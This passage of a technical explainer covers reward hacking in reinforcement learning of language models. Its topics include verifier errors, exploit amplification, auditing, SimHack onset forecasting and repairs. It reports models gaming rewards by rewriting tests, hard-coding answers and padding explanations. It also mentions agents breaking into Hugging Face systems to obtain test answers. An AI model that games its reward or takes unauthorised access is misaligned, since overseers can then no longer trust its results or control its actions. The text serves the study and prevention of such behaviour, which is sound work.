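For loops with 16 selection items, scoring the selected checkpoint on 64 fresh items removed the bias and cut the typical error by almost two-thirds. This used the equivalent of a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The remaining typical error, 5.7 points, was still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2. With 256 selection items, the loop's own score was slightly too high on average but closer to the truth than an estimate from 64 fresh items.

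A developer with a fixed number of gold items has to divide them between choosing a checkpoint and confirming its score. In the first example, using 100 items for each lowers the real lead from 1.5 to 1.1 points, because the choice is less accurate, but gives an unbiased score with a standard error of 5 points. The score stays unbiased only if the developer reports it whatever it is. If the developer reacts to a disappointing score by trying the second-best checkpoint on the same 100 items, those items become part of the selection, and confirming the new choice requires a fresh set.

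## What changes when the reward comes from a verifier?

If a verifier accepts every correct response and nothing else, the proxy reward and the gold reward are equal. One cannot rise while the other falls, so there is no overoptimisation and no need to look for a peak in the gold reward. The developer can train until the gains no longer justify the compute.

Gains from training with a verifier usually flatten. With GRPO, a prompt provides no learning signal if all its responses get the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight responses contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.9 and 8% for p = 0.99. It is also 8% for p = 0.01, so a flat reward curve may only mean that the remaining problems are too easy or too hard for the model. In that case, training on new problems may help more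 than stopping.

An exact verifier doesn't prevent other kinds of failure. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an exact reward with a high learning rate and no limit on the size of the gradient, and in one run the reward collapsed to 0.401. With smaller, limited steps, two runs rose from 0.731 to 0.838 and 0.905. This kind of collapse is at least easy to notice, because the training reward falls too.

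Most verifiers are not exact. The three Fibonacci tests described at the start accept a program that is far too slow, and a check on the final answer accepts a correct number reached by invalid reasoning. A wrong response that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can reinforce it just as strongly.

### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which we can call exploits. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), and a short block of training changes it by about

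(1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q).

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of the accepted ones are exploits, so 42% of all responses are correct. If a block of training raises acceptance to 62% and the exploit share to 33%, the model has become worse despite its higher reward, because only 41.5% of its responses are now correct.

In their idealised version of training, which follows the exact gradient, acceptance never falls, but the exploit share can rise or fall depending on two effects. First, exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, which always tends to increase that share, and more strongly as it grows. Second, an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour exploits, if exploits and correct responses have a lot in common, or it may work against exploits. The exploit share grows when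 the sum of the two effects is positive.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with different starting exploit shares. With 10%, correctness rose with acceptance throughout the run, so the best decision was to keep training. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so it was best to stop at the peak. With 50%, it fell from the beginning, so it was best not to train at all. These percentages are specific to the simulation, but the results show why a developer should check some accepted responses before training starts.

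They also tested a 500-million-parameter language model on a task that required replacing every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so copying the hint was enough to earn the reward. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't indicate how often it happens, because the researchers deliberately made exploits as common as correct answers in the initial mixture.

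No analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect that a verifier is accepting wrong responses. Two tasks could have the same prompts and verifier but differ in whether all the accepted responses are correct. Training would produce the same responses, rewards and gradients in both, so any alarm based on them would go off equally often. Moya and colleagues prove this for a monitor that has no other information about correctness. A person who reads the accepted responses does have other information, and can therefore catch errors that the verifier missed.

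Such checks, or audits, are fairly efficient with a verifier because the training log already gives p, so the developer needs to estimate only q. If the verifier accepts 80% of responses and 30% of those are exploits, auditing 100 accepted responses gives an estimate of correctness with a standard error of 3.7 points. Auditing 100 responses drawn from the full set, including rejected ones, would give a standard error of 5.0 points. This advantage depends on the verifier rarely rejecting correct responses.

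### Why training amplifies some exploits and suppresses others

In the exact setting from the section on KL budgets, a verifier like this would cause no overoptimisation. Exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the exploit share for that prompt does not change, and correctness rises along with acceptance. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way* and ask why real training departs from it.

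Much of their answer is that a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If "rewrite the tests" earns a reward on one programming problem, the update also makes it more likely on others. Training raises the trick's probability on problems where it works and lowers it on problems where it fails, and each change carries over to the rest. In a simplified version of their analysis, a wrong answer becomes more likely if the share of prompts where the verifier accepts it is larger than the model's overall pass rate. With a pass rate of 50%, an exploit that works on 90% of prompts would become more likely, and one that works on 5% would become less likely. The threshold rises as the model improves, so training can amplify an exploit early on and suppress it later.

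One experiment trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, which left the verifier's error rate unchanged. At the start, these exploits made up about 13% of accepted answers. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, exploits made up 16% of accepted answers after training, with a standard error of 5 points. At three times the learning rate, the shared exploit's share rose by 60 points. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the pattern.

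The simplified rule indicates only a direction, because Li and colleagues found other effects of about the same size. They have not tested the rule on a real language model. Still, it suggests that a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how soon a run should stop, since one trick that works on every problem may be more dangerous than many errors that each affect a single problem.

### Seven flawed verifiers compared with an exact one

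Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the errors of a gold judge by choosing a task where a program can compute the true reward. The model receives a set of access rules and an AI agent's request to use a software tool, and explains why the rules allowed or blocked the request. Ten features describe each request, such as the user's role and whether the data include passwords. There are only 124,416 combinations, so the program can determine exactly which features were enough to settle each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a set of features sufficient to settle the decision that the explanation cited).

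The researchers made seven types of flawed verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every response in the background. They also measured each verifier's selection error on explanations written for this purpose. Selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They audited the verifiers once before training, using one fixed set of access rules, and again after these runs had finished, using the training rules. The selection errors and over-scoring in the table come from the second audit. Neither audit needs a trained model, so a developer could do both before training.

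The true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average over-scoring | Steps without signal, of 150 | True reward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0% | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 21% | +0.19 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
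| Recall only: does the explanation include the features that matter? | 19% | +0.05 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: does it state the right decision? | 45% | +0.16 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads 5% of features | 8% | −0.03 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features | 19% | −0.06 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: misreads 30% of features | 35% | −0.12 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated: one access rule is missing | 7% | −0.08 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
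| Coarse: cannot tell similar features apart | 4% | +0.02 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | −0.07 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest overoptimisation. Citing every feature always settles the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the proxy reward on held-out requests ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations came to use fewer words, so a check on length would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier also led to padding.

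Training on the outcome-only verifier had little effect. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group got full marks and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The final true reward of 0.714 is within measurement error of the starting value.

With noise, the model received a learning signal at every step, but part of that signal was wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues call this dilution, a term that may understate the harm. When 15% or 30% of features were misread, training left the model 5 to 9 points below where it started.

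The other three verifiers did little or no harm. The outdated one scored explanations far too low but still ranked them almost correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on rankings. This verifier resembles the proxy with a constant offset discussed at the start.

The developer should therefore stop some of these runs because they do harm, and others because their rewards no longer provide a training signal. The developer can easily detect a lack of signal without gold measurements by checking the log for how many groups received identical rewards. The runs with the outdated, coarse and judge verifiers did not overoptimise, and stopping them very early would have lost most of the improvement.

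The verifier's score does not separate these cases. At the end of training, it was 1.000 for the judge, outcome-only and recall-only runs and one of the sufficiency runs, but their true rewards were 0.865, 0.714, 0.692 and 0.667, respectively.

### What an audit before training can predict

Selection error did separate them reasonably well, especially in combination with the direction of the verifier's errors. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward reached by training on the exact verifier minus the true reward reached with the flawed one. In the first set of experiments, it roughly followed

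damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a signal,

where b was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16. The researchers did this audit and fitted b after the runs had finished, so the match shows that the formula describes them, not that it can predict new ones.

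The audit also fits a result that the researchers did not expect. At the start of training, the language-model judge gave an average score of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, and they informally expected the model to exploit the judge. Instead, the run ended level with exact-reward training, and the later audit found a selection error of only 9%. This was one run with one judge.

After completing the audit, they repeated the training with different software, two base models and several setups. The general pattern held. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and verifiers that scored too high again did more damage for the same selection error. But the damage was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. In the first repeat, the formula predicted 0.31 and the result was 0.08. They tested whether the number of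 trainable parameters, numerical precision or longer training explained the difference, and none did.

A developer can therefore use an audit like this to decide which verifiers to distrust, but not to predict how many points a run will lose or to choose the step at which to halt it. Damage is also measured against a model trained on an exact reward. A model that ends 0.08 below that one may still have improved throughout its own run, and stopping it earlier would then not have helped.

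Small pilot runs can be misleading too. With one base model, the sufficiency verifier did almost no damage (0.02), but the damage rose to 0.09 when the researchers gave the model more supervised training first. A weak model may fail to exploit a verifier that a stronger model would.

### Setting a step limit from a forecast

*SimHack* defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. The programming problems in its 325 training runs had one of two loopholes, which let the model either write its own version of the test function or pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

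The simulator stores the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else for each prompt, rather than running the language model. It draws simulated responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real runs, including how success on one prompt changes behaviour on others. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible onset steps for a training setup that nobody has run yet.

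The simulator learned from ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, then forecast the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight setups. The 11.3% error mentioned earlier is the average over those setups. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same setup gave an average error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot from run to run. For one setup both errors were exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset, in which case the method records the last step. Without that setup, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

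A developer choosing a step limit in advance should set it below the median, since half of all runs would reach onset before the median. *SimHack* also forecasts the 20th percentile, the step by which only one run in five has reached onset. This is the best limit if each step of training after onset is four times as bad as each step given up before it. If it is nineteen times as bad, the 5th percentile is the best limit.

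The simulator's forecast of the 20th percentile is less impressive than its forecast of the median. Its average loss was 7.9%, on a scale that penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones, and five real runs gave an almost equally low loss of 8.3%. A loss of 7.9% corresponds to a forecast that is 10% too late or 39% too early, so if the simulator put the 20th percentile at step 180, a developer might set the limit at about step 160. For the worst of the eight setups, the loss was 15.6%, which could mean a forecast almost 20% too late.

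Stopping at the predicted onset would often be too late, even if the forecast were perfect, because half the responses are already exploits by then. The simulator produces the whole curve, so a developer could instead stop at the step where it predicts exploits will reach 5%, but the published tests measure accuracy only at the 50% threshold. The method also needs earlier runs in which someone has identified the exploit, so it cannot warn of a new one.

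Forecasts can also help a developer change the training setup so that a longer run is safe. The researchers used the simulator to pick four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four simpler orderings, including a random one. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier onset than many of the other orderings, possibly because it left the hard problems until the end, when few correct answers competed with the exploit.

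### When stopping earlier is not the remedy

Stopping early improves the final model only if further training would make it worse. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests. When they extended the runs on their easiest set of problems from 400 to 800 steps, the rate of hacking and performance changed only slightly. Stopping at step 400 would have saved half the compute and produced about the same model. They did not extend the runs on harder problems.

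The choice of problems mattered more. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, all ten runs ended up hacking. On the easiest set, where it initially solved 49%, six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Starting with easy problems, however, brings hacking forward. Both results make sense if correct answers hold exploits back, because an easier set supplies correct answers throughout the run, while an easy-first ordering uses them up early.

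Repairing the verifier may do more than either. Li and colleagues compared two repairs in their multiplication experiment. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors that differed between problems. After training at the lower learning rate, the first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have told from the training curve which repair had worked. The difference may be smaller in a real language model, whose mistakes are rarely identical across prompts.

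If the verifier is right about what it checks but ignores something important, the developer can add that to the reward. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied verifiers that check constraints such as "include exactly five numbers" but not whether the response answers the question. One commercial model satisfied the five-number constraint with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Across five model setups, training on the verifier alone raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a language-model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

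The repair uses the reference policy to score how natural a response would be as an answer to the question without the constraint. Rewarding this score directly failed because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. The repair therefore gives a small bonus only to responses that score within a middle range. The bottom of the range is the score of the reference policy's own answer with the constraint, and the top is the score of its answer without it. A response above the top gets no reward at all. With this change, the share of satisfied constraints rose to 34.6%, and the quality rating was 4.6, slightly higher than before training.

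On the smallest model, Yoon and colleagues also tried to protect quality with a stronger KL penalty. A penalty strong enough to restore the original rating raised the share of satisfied constraints only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while the repaired reward reached 28.8% at about the same quality. Since a KL penalty often acts like early stopping, stopping early would probably also have lost most of the gain, although they did not test this directly.

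Audits can also correct the training itself. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues used audited answers to estimate which changes to the model would make exploits less likely. They removed any part of those changes that would affect overall acceptance, then added the rest to each update. 97.2% of test answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Ordinary training had lowered correctness, so no stopping rule could have come close to these results. But this method uses far more gold labels than a stopping rule would, and once those labels influence training, the developer needs separate ones to measure progress.

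### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

An exploit that a model learns on one task may carry over to others. Arunkumar and colleagues took the model that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on 80 requests under real, publicly available access rules that it had not seen in training. It still cited almost everything, with a recall of 97% and a precision of only 70%. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed this habit, because the model scored highest of the six compared, though the differences were within the margin of error.

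Other work suggests the effects can be much broader. Wong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as evidence that models progress from simple exploits to more complex ones, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that reward hacking can make a model misaligned more generally. *SimHack* cites *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) for the possibility that hacking during training leads to harmful actions after deployment. Wong and colleagues also mention an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some people have suggested reward hacking as one explanation, but a suggested explanation is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

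If hacking spreads in this way, training too long does more harm than the gold reward on the training task would suggest. Going back to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage, but the developer needs to know that the checkpoint is unaffected. A model can exploit the reward in 10% or 20% of its responses well before it reaches the 50% that defines onset, so a checkpoint from just before onset may already be affected. The developer can test candidate checkpoints on unrelated tasks, and set the step limit at a lower percentile of the forecast than they would if compute and lost accuracy were the only concerns.
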